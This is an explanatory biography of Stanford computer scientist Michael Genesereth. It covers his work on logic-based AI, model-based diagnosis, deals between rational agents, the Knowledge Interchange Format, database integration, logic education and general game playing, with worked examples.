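# Michael Genesereth's work in computational logic, general game playing and computational law

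## Education, Stanford career and teaching

Michael Genesereth (born 1948) is an American computer scientist and logician who has taught at Stanford University since 1979. He works in computational logic, which uses formal logic to represent knowledge and programs to draw conclusions from it. Most of his work involves writing down what people know about a subject as explicit facts and rules, then having a general-purpose program reason from them. Over four decades, he and his students have applied this method to faulty computer hardware, databases that store the same information in different ways, games that are new to the program, and the law.

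Michael Genesereth is an associate professor in Stanford University's computer science department, according to his department page, though some other biographies call him a professor. Stanford Law School also lists him as an associate professor of law "by courtesy", a secondary affiliation for someone whose main post is in another department. He directs the Logic Group, a research group in computer science, and is a founder of CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics. He has been CodeX's research director since 2005, according to a longer Stanford profile. He has co-founded several companies, including Teknowledge and Symbium.

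### From Macsyma to Stanford

Genesereth earned a bachelor's degree in physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1972, then a master's (1974) and a doctorate (1978) in applied mathematics at Harvard. As a graduate student he worked on Macsyma, a computer algebra system, which manipulates formulas as symbols. Macsyma was powerful but hard to use. Genesereth addressed this problem in a 1977 paper, "The Difficulties of Using Macsyma and the Functions of User Aids", and in his dissertation, *Automated Consultation for Complex Computer Systems*, which presented an automated adviser for Macsyma's users. His supervisors were Thomas Cheatham at Harvard and Joel Moses at MIT.

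He joined the Stanford faculty the year after his doctorate. He was program chair of the third national conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and sat on the association's council until 1985. The association elected him to its first group of fellows in 1990.

### Facts, rules and deduction

On its website the Stanford Logic Group explains computational logic by a comparison with arithmetic. Everyone knows that computers can compute with numbers, and the group wants them to reason logically as well. A small family is enough to show what this involves. Suppose someone gives a computer three facts:

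- Ann is a parent of Ben.
- Ben is a parent of Cora.
- Ben is a parent of Dan.

Add one rule. A rule is a sentence of the form "if these conditions hold, then this conclusion holds", and this one defines a grandparent:

- If X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z.

None of the facts mentions grandparents. A user can still ask whether Ann is a grandparent of Cora, and a program can work out the answer as follows:

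1. It matches the question with the conclusion of the rule, which makes X Ann and Z Cora.
2. It now has two conditions to establish: Ann is a parent of some Y, and that same Y is a parent of Cora.
3. The first fact satisfies the first condition if Y is Ben.
4. The second condition has become "Ben is a parent of Cora", which is the second fact.
5. Both conditions hold, so Ann is a grandparent of Cora.

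The last step uses *modus ponens*, which infers "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". The whole process is deduction, which means drawing conclusions that must be true if the stated facts and rules are true. If Ann is not actually Ben's mother, the first fact is wrong, but the reasoning is still correct.

The program can answer other questions from the same four sentences. Asked for all of Ann's grandchildren, it finds Cora and Dan, and asked for Dan's grandparents, it uses the rule in reverse and finds Ann. A conventional programmer might write a separate procedure for each question, whereas in logic programming, the programmer writes only the facts and rules and asks the computer what follows from them. Prolog is the best-known language for this. In 1985, Genesereth and Matthew Ginsberg, a postdoctoral researcher in the Logic Group, published an article on logic programming in *Communications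 of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine.

### The Logic Group

The group brings together Stanford faculty, staff and students with visitors from companies and other universities. Its research is mainly theoretical, on topics such as automated deduction and databases that can infer facts nobody has entered. But it is also firmly committed to commercial and social applications, on the grounds that they test the theory and reveal new problems for it. Logical spreadsheets, in which logical rules connect the cells, are one theoretical idea with an obvious office use.

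An older membership page of the Stanford Logic Group lists 22 former doctoral students. Among them, Stuart Russell later became a leading writer on AI safety. Jeffrey Rosenschein worked with Genesereth on how programs with different interests can reach agreements, and Illah Nourbakhsh worked with him on mobile robots that must plan with incomplete information. Vishal Sikka co-wrote a 1991 report on faster automatic theorem proving. Their work covers different subjects but shares the use of explicit descriptions that a program can reason about. The group's fullest early account of that idea is a textbook.

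### The 1987 textbook and its critics

Genesereth wrote *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (1987) with Nils Nilsson (1933–2019), a Stanford colleague who had earlier helped to build STRIPS, a program that planned sequences of actions. The book begins with declarative knowledge, which is expressed as sentences rather than built into a program's instructions. Its early examples include toy blocks, electronic circuits and algebra. The sentences are written in the predicate calculus, a standard formal logic that can express "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some".

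According to a publisher's-style summary, the first part of *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* also introduces resolution, a single powerful method of inference that works by contradiction. To prove that Ann is a grandparent of Cora, a program first assumes that she is not. Since a parent of a parent is a grandparent, no child of Ann's can then be a parent of Cora. But Ben is a child of Ann's and a parent of Cora, so the assumption is false. Later chapters go beyond strict deduction to induction, reasoning under uncertainty, and nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion.

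Nilsson's essay *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* (1987), which refers readers to the textbook for the full treatment, gives an argument for putting knowledge in sentences that goes back to the AI pioneer John McCarthy in 1958. A machine can use a sentence for purposes its designer never foresaw, and people can change a sentence more easily than a program. In the most extreme version of this approach, which the textbook's thirteenth chapter explores, the procedures for reasoning and choosing actions stay the same for every task, and the sentences contain everything specific to a task. Nilsson admitted that nobody yet knew how far this approach could be taken while keeping the machine reasonably efficient.

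Drew McDermott of Yale reviewed *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* in *AI Magazine* (Vol. 10, No. 3, 1989), which also carried a response by Nilsson. Stephen Smoliar and John Sowa reviewed the book in *Artificial Intelligence* the same year, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a review under the book's title in 1990. McDermott had already attacked the logical approach, known as the "logicist" position, in "A Critique of Pure Reason". Reichgelt (1987), summarizing that paper, counted McDermott among those who had themselves adopted the position.

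Lawrence Birnbaum of Northwestern University made the most detailed criticism. *Rigor mortis* (Birnbaum, 1991) responds to Nilsson's essay, not the textbook, but criticizes the same approach. Birnbaum gave the logicists considerable credit for making researchers think about what a machine needs to know and for largely winning the argument for declarative knowledge. But he objected to their hope of writing knowledge down without regard to its use.

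The best evidence for this is an old experiment with Cordell Green's program QA3, one of the first serious attempts to solve problems by theorem proving. Green tried it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and on writing a sorting program. Whether QA3 found a solution depended critically on how Green phrased the axioms, even when two phrasings were logically equivalent. Nilsson largely conceded this drawback: "A price does have to be paid for generality." He proposed adding sentences that advise the program on how to use its knowledge, and replacing deduction with direct computation wherever that was quicker. He could also cite working systems, including Genesereth's DART, a program for equipment design and repair. Green's result shows that a designer can't ignore how a program will use the facts, but not that logic fails in practice.

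Exceptions are a harder problem. The rule that a car will start if there is fuel in the tank and someone turns the key is false if the fuel is mostly water or, in McCarthy's example, if there is a potato in the exhaust pipe. No one can list every such case in advance. Nilsson replied that scientific theories are also imperfect but useful in the meantime. He favoured adding the condition "unless something is abnormal" to the rule and having the machine assume as few abnormalities as the facts allow. Birnbaum was unpersuaded, and cited a puzzle by Steve Hanks and McDermott. Someone loads a gun and later shoots Fred with it, and a machine should conclude that Fred is dead. But Nilsson's favoured method also allows a story in which the gun somehow became unloaded in between and Fred lives. It is hard to be confident in the method with thousands of sentences if it gives unintended answers with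 three or four.

Contradictions are another problem, because in standard logic any conclusion follows from two sentences that contradict each other. One bad entry can therefore ruin a whole store of knowledge, yet people hold conflicting beliefs all the time and get by. Nilsson proposed keeping several separate theories and choosing between them according to the problem, as physicists do with wave and particle theories of light. Birnbaum thought, it seems correctly, that this conceded the point, because theories that suit different purposes are not independent of purpose.

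All three objections apply most strongly to a machine that is supposed to know about the everyday world. They are weaker where people have set the rules themselves, as in a board game, and Genesereth's later work was mostly on such subjects. Logic-based AI as a whole also became more specialised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003, revised 2024), the philosophical ambitions of McCarthy's circle have persisted, but mostly within knowledge representation, a subfield that took shape in the 1980s and has had its own conferences since 1989.

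### Teaching logic

Genesereth has taught logic to a much wider audience than AI researchers. By 2024, he had been teaching *Introduction to Logic* for 30 years (Stanford University, *Michael Genesereth is on a mission to bring logic education*, 2024). In the mid-2000s he put the materials online, with interactive exercises and reasoning tools that he and his graduate students had built. The university says it became a free online course open to anyone in 2010, and hundreds of thousands of people have enrolled.

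Genesereth wrote the accompanying textbook, *Introduction to Logic, Third Edition*, with Eric Kao, who earned his doctorate at Stanford. The first edition came out in 2012. Genesereth also wrote *Introduction to Logic Programming* (2020) with Vinay Chaudhri.

His teaching relies on Herbrand semantics, named after the French logician Jacques Herbrand. In the usual treatment of the predicate calculus, a student has to consider every collection of objects that the sentences might be about. Herbrand semantics allows only objects that the language names, so a possible world is a list of which basic sentences are true. For the four people in the family above, there are 16 sentences of the form "this person is a parent of that one", which makes 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible worlds. A conclusion about parents follows if it is true in every world where the premises are true. Birnbaum, however,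 opened *Rigor mortis* with a story about a colleague who wanted new AI students to learn Herbrand's theorem, which he offered as a sign of puzzling priorities.

The online course had a side effect. High-school students signed up and tended to do well, and Genesereth concluded that he was teaching undergraduates something that schools could teach. Few American high schools offer logic as a subject of its own. In 2016 he launched an effort to change that, which became Logic For All, a programme of summer camps for students and training for teachers. (The university's article counts nine years of camps by 2024, which would put the first in about 2015.)

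There is little evidence of what the programme achieves. Stanford University quotes Bob Luciano, a computer science teacher in Easton, Pennsylvania, who uses parts of the course. Nobody at his school had passed the Advanced Placement computer science exam before he began teaching it, and now more than 30 students pass each year, but this may owe more to having a good teacher than to the logic. Nisanti Wilmot, who taught the course as an elective in Morgan Hill, California, heard from former students that it had prepared them for discrete mathematics at college. This is more direct evidence of the course's effect, though it comes from a few students who came back to visit.

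Genesereth's largest effort for schools is the International Logic Olympiad, where he is academic director. According to the Olympiad's *About ILO*, Stanford and the non-profit Luminas started it in 2024. In the first year, teams took three rounds of online tests, and the best teams came to Stanford in July for further exams, logic puzzles and strategy games. More than 3,500 students from 2,100 schools in 92 countries took part.

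The format has since changed. According to the International Logic Olympiad's *How Is The Olympiad Structured?*, students in the 2026 contest competed as individuals in April, and only the finalists formed teams, for three days at Stanford in July. There is now a junior division for children of about 11 to 14. After the 2026 final, the organisers reported more than 6,100 participants from 3,800 schools in 104 countries since 2024. The Olympiad has reached new countries, but if the organisers counted the same way throughout, the 2025 and 2026 contests together drew about 2,600 students, fewer than the first contest alone. Genesereth's own test of success was whether the contest would lead schools to offer logic courses and students to take them.

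## Research on diagnosis, agents and data sharing, and the first companies

### Finding faults from a design

DART, the repair program that Nilsson cited in defence of logic-based AI, was one of Genesereth's main projects in the early 1980s. Most diagnostic programs of the time reasoned from symptoms. Mycin, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on bacterial infections, used several hundred rules linking signs and test results to likely causes, and its designers had to get those rules from specialists. This approach suits medicine, where nobody has a complete account of how the body works. The manufacturer of a new computer, by contrast, has its full design, but no specialist has yet seen the machine go wrong.

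Genesereth therefore turned to model-based diagnosis, which finds a fault by comparing a device's behaviour with what a description of its design predicts. He set out the method in "The Use of Design Descriptions in Automated Diagnosis" (1984). The DART program takes a description of a device's parts, what each part does and how they connect. Its reasoning procedure is the same for every device, so an engineer can use it on a different machine by changing only the description. Genesereth thought the method could work for anything from digital circuits to nuclear reactors.

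A full adder, a small circuit that adds three binary digits, shows how this works. Its answer has two digits, a carry and a sum. For example, 1 + 0 + 1 is two, which is 10 in binary, so the carry is 1 and the sum is 0. The circuit has five gates. An XOR gate gives 1 if its two inputs differ, an AND gate gives 1 if both are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is. The design predicts these outputs for two tests:

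| Gate | Its inputs | Test 1: A=1, B=0, C=1 | Test 2: A=1, B=1, C=0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR-1 | A, B | 1 | 0 |
| XOR-2 | XOR-1, C | 0 (the sum) | 0 (the sum) |
| AND-1 | A, B | 0 | 1 |
| AND-2 | XOR-1, C | 1 | 0 |
| OR | AND-1, AND-2 | 1 (the carry) | 1 (the carry) |

Suppose a technician runs test 1 and gets the right sum, 0, but a carry of 0 instead of 1. Suppose also that only one gate has failed. XOR-2 has no connection to the carry, so it could not have caused the error. XOR-1 affects the carry, but if it had wrongly given 0, the sum would have been wrong too. AND-1 should give 0, and if it had given 1, the carry would still have been 1. The faulty gate must therefore be AND-2 or OR.

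Test 2 distinguishes between them. The carry should again be 1, this time through AND-1, but the technician again gets 0 with a correct sum. Only a fault in AND-1 or OR could cause that, and OR is the only gate whose failure explains both results. Nobody had to write a rule describing the symptoms of a faulty OR gate.

Genesereth accepted that DART's generality made it do extra work on small problems, the same drawback Nilsson had conceded. But he argued that it more than made up for this on large problems because it could use descriptions at several levels of detail. In a machine with ten boards, each with ten chips of ten gates, a program that finds the bad board, then the bad chip and then the bad gate considers 30 suspects instead of 1,000.

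A design description also omits accidental connections, such as a stray drop of solder joining two wires that should be separate. A program that relies on the listed connections will then look for the fault in the wrong place. Randall Davis of MIT, who was working on model-based diagnosis at the same time, studied this kind of fault.

Johan de Kleer had developed an early model-based diagnosis system by 1976, so accounts that credit Genesereth with inventing the method are too generous. Still, the 1984 paper was influential enough for *Artificial Intelligence* to include it in a 1993 retrospective on the journal's first fifty volumes. Genesereth's contribution to that issue, "From Dart to Designworld", chronicles the Logic Group's work on automated engineering. Designworld extended the use of design descriptions from repair to manufacture. An engineer entered the design of a small electronic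 circuit, robots assembled it, and the system could diagnose the finished product if it failed.

In about 2000, long after researchers had settled on models, most commercial diagnosis still used handwritten rules because they were fast, cheap and easy to build into equipment.

### Cooperation between rational agents

In the early 1980s, researchers who studied several programs working together almost always gave them the same goal or goals that did not conflict. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) called this the "benevolent agent assumption" and dropped it. For example, two automated secretaries arranging a meeting have different employers to satisfy. Even robots building a space station together may come into conflict if one runs low on fuel. Jeffrey Rosenschein, who later moved to the Hebrew University, describes the paper as the first AI research to analyse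 such interactions with game theory.

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will choose. With commonly used numbers, the payoffs are as follows (the first player's comes first):

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

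If the second player cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for both players whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 3. This can happen even if the players aren't selfish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a group whose members rationally pursue goals of any kind may all do worse than if they had not.

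Genesereth, Matthew Ginsberg and Rosenschein looked for a way to avoid mutual defection without any messages. They circulated a report on it in 1984 and published *Cooperation Without Communication* (1986) at the AAAI conference in Philadelphia. The argument for defecting assumes that the other player's move is independent of one's own. They instead considered two agents that use the same decision procedure. Because the game looks the same from both sides, both agents must make the same move, and each gets 3 if they cooperate or 1 if they defect. They then applied the idea of rationality to whole procedures as well as single moves, and concluded that the rational procedure cooperates because it yields the higher payoff.

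Most game theorists reject this kind of argument. In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, the economists Dekel and Gul agree that two rational players will make the same move, but only because both will defect. A player who considers cooperating is considering departing from what the theory predicts. It makes no sense to assume that the other player will depart from it too, because the theory predicted matching moves only if both players behaved as expected.

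Rosenschein and Genesereth complained that game theorists took some kinds of behaviour for granted without defining rationality precisely or stating what the players know about each other. The two researchers wanted to spell out such assumptions and find out what follows from each, so that engineers could build agents whose strategies are provably rational.

Dekel and Gul seem to be right about two people who merely resemble each other, but their objection is weaker for two copies of one program. If one copy cooperates, so does the other, so a designer who chooses the program is choosing between payoffs of 3 each and 1 each. This works only if each agent has good reason to believe it is facing a copy, because a program that cooperates with everyone gets nothing from an opponent that defects.

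### Binding deals

*Deals Among Rational Agents* instead lets agents make binding promises. The two agents simultaneously reveal which outcomes they would accept and what move each will make if there is no deal. If both accept the same outcome, it becomes the deal. If they have several in common, a fair arbiter chooses one.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Rosenschein and Genesereth made two assumptions about the other agent. One is that its offers are rational. The other is that its offers are fixed in advance, so nothing in one's own list can alter them. This rules out a perverse opponent who will accept your favourite outcome, but only if you have also offered one that is bad for you. Both agents must also know that both are reasoning from these assumptions. Cooperation then follows:

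1. The first agent offers its best outcome, in which it defects and the other cooperates. Offering one's best outcome can never do any harm.
2. It does not offer the reverse, which would give it nothing, because it can do at least as well with no deal.
3. It can leave out mutual defection, because both agents prefer mutual cooperation.
4. It knows that the other agent won't offer to take nothing either, so its own favourite outcome will find no match. Adding mutual cooperation to the list can therefore only help.
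5. The second agent reasons in the same way. Mutual cooperation is the only outcome on both lists, so it becomes the deal.

The proof is sound, but it relies heavily on the promise being binding. If the agents could talk but not bind themselves, each could promise to cooperate and then defect for a payoff of 5. Game theorists would say that enforcement has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a different game, and Rosenschein and Genesereth more or less agreed, writing that with communication "there is no dilemma". This objection matters less in software than in philosophy, since a designer can sometimes build the enforcement in.

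The deals also solve a problem that the earlier work could not. Sometimes two outcomes are equally good for everyone, as when two robots need to use different doors and it does not matter which robot uses which. Without communication, the robots have no way to settle on the same outcome. If they can make deals, both robots offer both outcomes and the arbiter picks one.

The method is less convincing when the agents have to decide how hard to bargain. In the game of Chicken, the agents can insist on good terms and get 3 each, or accept more outcomes and let the arbiter choose at random among payoffs of 2, 3 and 5. These average 3.33, so both agents do better by being flexible. But an agent that expects the other to be flexible will offer only the outcome worth 5 to itself, and if both do this there is no deal. Rosenschein and Genesereth suggested package offers, which an agent must accept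 or reject as a whole. For example, two people who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events could agree to let chance decide.

For some of these games, they also had to assume that the two agents are equally tough bargainers. This assumption requires comparing how much each agent values an outcome, which they acknowledged utility theory does not ordinarily allow.

In 2007 the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems gave the 1985 paper its influential paper award. By then Rosenschein had moved on to designing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested agents have no reason to lie. He and Gilad Zlotkin collected much of this work in their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994).

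### A common language for programs

Even programs with the same goal cannot work together if they store information in different ways. A payroll program might record monthly pay in dollars, while a tax program uses yearly income in euros. A programmer can write a translator between the two, but the number of translators grows quickly as programs are added. Ten programs that all exchange information need 90, one for each direction between each pair. If each program translates only to and from a common language, 20 are enough.

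Genesereth's proposal for the common language was the Knowledge Interchange Format (KIF), which he described at a conference in 1991. He wrote the 1992 reference manual with Richard Fikes, a Stanford colleague who had built the planning program STRIPS with Nilsson. KIF is essentially the predicate calculus in a form that is easy to type. The rule about grandparents from the family example looks like this:

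`(=> (and (parent ?x ?y) (parent ?y ?z)) (grandparent ?x ?z))`

The arrow means "if … then", and the question marks show which terms are variables. KIF can also express definitions, rules with exceptions, and sentences about other sentences. Each program can keep its own internal format and use KIF only for exchange.

KIF defines logical words such as "and" and "if", but not ordinary terms such as "salary". Two programs can write correct KIF and still disagree about whether a salary includes bonuses, so they also need a shared vocabulary. Genesereth and Steven Ketchpel included one in the design they described in "Software Agents" (1994). Each message's content is written in KIF, using terms from the shared vocabulary, and is wrapped in an outer language that marks it as a question, an answer or a request. They defined a software agent as a program that communicates correctly in such a language.

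The PACT experiment, which Genesereth and seven co-authors reported in 1993, was an early trial of the idea in engineering. Several research groups connected design systems they had built separately, including Designworld. Each system modelled a different aspect of the same small robotic arm, and the systems exchanged information through shared languages while keeping their own internal models.

KIF later led to Common Logic, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2007 and revised in 2018. Common Logic allows several notations that share the same semantics, so a program can translate between them without changing what a sentence means. One of the notations is closely based on KIF.

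### One question, several databases

Infomaster, which Genesereth built with Arthur Keller and Oliver Duschka, applied the same approach to databases. From 1995 it combined rental housing advertisements from several newspapers, and the group later used it for a catalogue of housewares from different suppliers. Users could search as if there were a single database, although the information stayed in the original sources.

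Suppose someone wants a two-bedroom flat in Palo Alto for less than $1,500 a month. One newspaper lists monthly rents, and another lists weekly rents and calls the town "PA". Infomaster has rules that relate each source's terms to a common set. It uses these rules to find which sources could hold an answer, rewrite the question for each one, and convert the results into a single list. A programmer can add a third newspaper by writing rules for it, without changing the existing rules.

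This becomes harder when the sources hold only indirect information. Suppose a database records only who is whose grandparent, and a user asks for all of Cora's ancestors. The definition of an ancestor is recursive, meaning it refers to itself: a parent is an ancestor, and so is any parent of an ancestor. This definition depends entirely on parents, which the database does not list.

Duschka and Genesereth solved this problem in "Answering Recursive Queries Using Views" (1997). Their method reverses each source's description. If Ann is Cora's grandparent, then Ann must have a child who is Cora's parent. The program creates a placeholder for this unknown child and records that Ann is the placeholder's parent and that the placeholder is Cora's parent. It can then apply the ordinary definition of an ancestor and include Ann in the answer. It leaves out the placeholder because the user wants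 actual names.

They proved that no other query of the same type, using the same sources, would find more correct answers. They also proved that no program can tell in every case whether the sources are enough to answer a recursive query completely. The paper won the best paper prize at the 1997 Symposium on Principles of Database Systems, a leading conference on database theory.

### The first companies

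Stanford University names Genesereth as a founder of Teknowledge, CommerceNet and Mergent Systems. Teknowledge started in 1981 and sold expert systems and the tools for building them. Its other founders included Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, and Frederick Hayes-Roth. Its best-known tools, S.1 and M.1, descended from Mycin, which used the symptom-based approach that DART was meant to improve on. Teknowledge merged with American Cimflex, a factory automation company, in 1989 and eventually went into bankruptcy.

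CommerceNet was a non-profit consortium started in 1994 to promote business over the internet, which few companies had tried. Jay "Marty" Tenenbaum, a co-author of the PACT paper, led its creation with support from the US government. CommerceNet brought together companies that would otherwise have competed to test online catalogues, payments and security. It outlived its original purpose and later turned to research and to backing new ventures.

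Mergent Systems made software for searching and combining suppliers' product catalogues. Infomaster's housewares catalogue had addressed much the same problem, but that does not prove that Mergent used the university's software. Commerce One, which ran online marketplaces where companies bought from one another, acquired Mergent in 2000. The internet boom ended soon afterwards, and Commerce One filed for bankruptcy in 2004.

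## General game playing

In the early 2000s, Genesereth's group turned to games, whose rules are complete and exact, so a program needs no everyday knowledge to follow them. AI researchers had long used games as tests, reasoning that a program that thinks better should win more often. But Genesereth thought even the most famous victories had limited value. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could not play draughts. Its programmers had done most of the interesting analysis in advance, and all of it was about chess. In his article "General Game Playing" in Communications of the ACM (2026), Genesereth wrote that such systems "might as well be tele-operated".

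General game playing (GGP) means building programs to play games that their programmers do not know in advance. The program receives the rules of a game and must analyze and play it without human help.

The idea of general game playing predates Genesereth's work. In 1968 the French AI pioneer Jacques Pitrat described a program that could in principle play any chess-like board game from its rules. In the early 1990s Barney Pell, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, wrote METAGAMER, which could play unfamiliar chess-like games. He also wrote a program to generate such games and proposed a competition between general players. The Stanford group extended the idea from chess-like games to almost anything that changes in separate steps, including puzzles and cooperative games. In 2005 Genesereth, Pell and Nathaniel Love, a Stanford doctoral student, announced a competition that *Regular Boardgames*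 (2019) treats as the start of the field's modern era.

### Describing a game in logic

A general player needs rules in a form it can reason about. The Game Description Language (GDL) is the group's logic language for this purpose. It treats each position in a game as a set of facts, much like a small database, and has a few words with fixed meanings:

| GDL | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `role(white)` | White is one of the players. |
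| `init(F)` | Fact F is true at the start. |
| `true(F)` | Fact F is true now. |
| `legal(P, A)` | Player P may take action A now. |
| `does(P, A)` | Player P takes action A on this turn. |
| `next(F)` | Fact F will be true after this turn. |
| `goal(P, V)` | Player P scores V, from 0 to 100, if the game ends here. |
| `terminal` | The game is over. |

The author of a game adds other words as needed. For noughts and crosses, `cell(2,2,b)` can mean that the middle square is blank, and `control(white)` that it is White's turn. Three of the rules are then as follows (capital letters are variables, and the arrow means "if"):

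- `legal(P, mark(R,C)) <= true(control(P)) & true(cell(R,C,b))`
- `next(cell(R,C,x)) <= true(cell(R,C,b)) & does(white, mark(R,C))`
- `next(control(black)) <= true(control(white))`

In English, a player may mark a blank square on their turn. If White marks a blank square, the square will contain a cross. Black's turn follows White's.

White's opening move works like this:

1. At the start, all nine squares are blank and White has control.
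2. White's program looks for legal moves. With P as White and both R (the row) and C (the column) as 2, the two conditions of the `legal` rule are true, so White may mark the middle square. The same reasoning allows the other eight.
3. Black's only legal action is to do nothing, because the original GDL expects an action from every player on every turn.
4. White chooses the middle, which adds the fact `does(white, mark(2,2))`.
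5. The `next` rules now give a cross in the middle square and control to Black.
6. Other rules carry over the eight blank squares. GDL needs them because a fact is false in the new position unless some rule makes it true.
7. Nobody has a line and the board is not full, so `terminal` is false and play continues.

If Black's program now checks the middle square, the `legal` rule fails because the square is no longer blank.

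The full description of noughts and crosses takes fewer than 50 lines and covers more than 5,000 positions. Chess has more than 10<sup>40</sup> positions, but Genesereth says its rules take about four pages. The files that programs exchange are usually written in a notation much like KIF, the group's earlier language for sharing knowledge.

### A match and the competition

A program called the game manager runs each match. It sends every player its role, the rules in GDL and two time limits. The start clock gives players time to study the rules, and the play clock limits each move. In the competition, players had 5 or 10 minutes to study and one minute per move, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules* (2015). If a player does not answer in time, the manager picks a legal move for it. The manager then sends each player the others' moves before the next turn.

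Organisers often replace the ordinary words in a game's description with nonsense. "Cell" might become "blorp" throughout, while GDL's own words, such as `legal`, stay the same. This prevents programmers from building in special tricks for words like "king" or "board".

The International General Game Playing Competition began at the 2005 AAAI conference with a prize of $10,000. Genesereth's Logic Group organised the competition, and Stanford's programs could not compete for the prize. AAAI's *General Game Playing Competition* (2007) thanks him for the financial contribution that made that year's award possible. In June 2007 each program played about 80 matches, and the finalists met in Vancouver in July.

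The competition usually attracted 10 to 15 entries a year. These were the winners:

| Year | Program | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Cluneplayer | Jim Clune (US) |
| 2006 | Fluxplayer | Stephan Schiffel and Michael Thielscher (Germany) |
| 2007, 2008, 2012 | CadiaPlayer | Yngvi Björnsson and Hilmar Finnsson (Iceland) |
| 2009, 2010 | Ary | Jean Méhat (France) |
| 2011, 2013 | TurboTurtle | Sam Schreiber (US) |
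| 2014 | Sancho | Draper and Rose (UK) |
| 2015 | Galvanise | Emslie (UK) |
| 2016 | WoodStock | Piette (France) |

The organisers suspended the international competition after 2016. Genesereth wrote in 2026 that regional contests continued and that there were rumours of a return.

In some years, the winning program also played an exhibition match against a person. The human won the first match and the computer won all the others. In 2012, CadiaPlayer beat Chris Welty, one of the developers of IBM's quiz-playing system Watson. These matches show that the programs could beat capable people at unfamiliar games, but playing one person who has had no time to practise is not a strong test.

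### From rules of thumb to random play

In a small game, a program can work out every possible continuation and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. In chess, it has to stop partway and estimate how good each position is. A chess programmer can base that estimate on a count of the pieces, but a GGP programmer does not know in advance whether the game will have pieces.

The first general players therefore used rules of thumb, or heuristics, that might apply to any game, such as keeping as many moves open as possible, restricting the opponent's moves, and preferring positions that resembled a win. Cluneplayer won the first competition by playing practice games during the start clock to decide how much weight to give each heuristic.

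The same method led Cluneplayer to lose the 2006 final to Fluxplayer. The game was draughts on a cylindrical board, and a player who could capture a piece had to do so. Cluneplayer had given great weight to restricting its opponent's moves, and the best way to do this was to offer a piece, since the opponent then had to take it. It therefore gave away pieces at every opportunity.

In 2007, CadiaPlayer introduced a better method, Monte Carlo search, which requires only the rules of the game. The program tests a move by playing out the rest of the game many times with random moves for every player, then averaging the scores. If a win scores 100 and a loss scores 0, a move that leads to three wins and one loss has an estimated value of 75.

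Monte Carlo tree search improves on this by spending more time on promising moves. A common version, called UCT, chooses the move to test next by adding a bonus to each average:

average score + C × √(ln N / n)

Here N is the total number of playouts so far, n is the number for this move, and C sets how willing the program is to explore. The bonus is large for a move that the program has rarely tried. Suppose a program has run 40 playouts on four moves, with a win worth 1, a loss worth 0 and C equal to 1:

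| Move | Playouts | Average | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| B | 6 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| C | 6 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| D | 20 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.03 |

D has the best average, so the program would play it if time ran out now. But the program tests B next, because six playouts are too few to rule B out. It applies the same formula to the opponent's replies and to the moves that follow them, gradually building a tree of the most important continuations.

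Genesereth and Björnsson reported in *The International General Game Playing Competition* (2013) that the results were dramatic, and almost every later player used some version of the method. It is weaker when the rules are complicated, because the program has time for only a few playouts, and when very few positions count as a win, because random play may never reach one.

### Programs that study the rules

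Genesereth was more interested in what a player could learn from a game's description before making a move. He calls this metagaming, and he told IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that the latest champions were a third generation of programs that did it well.

His favourite example is Hodgepodge, which combines two games, such as chess and Othello, with each player moving in both on every turn. If each game has 10 possible moves, there are 100 combinations per turn, and looking four turns ahead requires examining 100<sup>4</sup>, or 100 million, sequences. But a move in one game doesn't affect the position in the other. A program that detects this can search the games separately, examining 10<sup>4</sup> sequences in each, or 20,000 in total. It can often determine that the games are independent from the rules alone, in time proportional to the length of the game description.

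Genesereth's 2026 article gives timings for three games of this kind. In Multiple Switches, splitting the game cut a five-move search from about six hours to 210 milliseconds. Savings this large are exceptional because these games divide unusually neatly. In 2013, Genesereth and Björnsson wrote that nobody had yet used the technique effectively in competition.

A program can also rewrite the rules in an equivalent but faster form. Suppose a rule has three conditions: X is a piece, X can reach Y, and X belongs to White. It is quicker to check who owns X before looking up every square X can reach. In a similar example of Genesereth's, reordering the conditions reduces the worst-case time from n<sup>4</sup> to n<sup>3</sup>, where n is the number of objects. With 100 objects, the worst case is a hundred times faster.

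Metagaming partly answers Birnbaum's objection that people cannot write knowledge down without regard to its use, because the program can improve the phrasing on its own. It works best when the rules are short and complete, unlike everyday knowledge.

### Where the intelligence lies

Genesereth told IEEE Spectrum that specialised programs raise the question of "where is the intelligence in artificial intelligence". The intelligence might be in the program that follows a recipe, or in the programmer who invented the recipe. He says success at GGP depends on the player's intelligence and not just its programmer's. He also sees the field as a way to define rational behaviour for a program with limited time and information, and as a step towards software that can follow the rules of businesses and governments.

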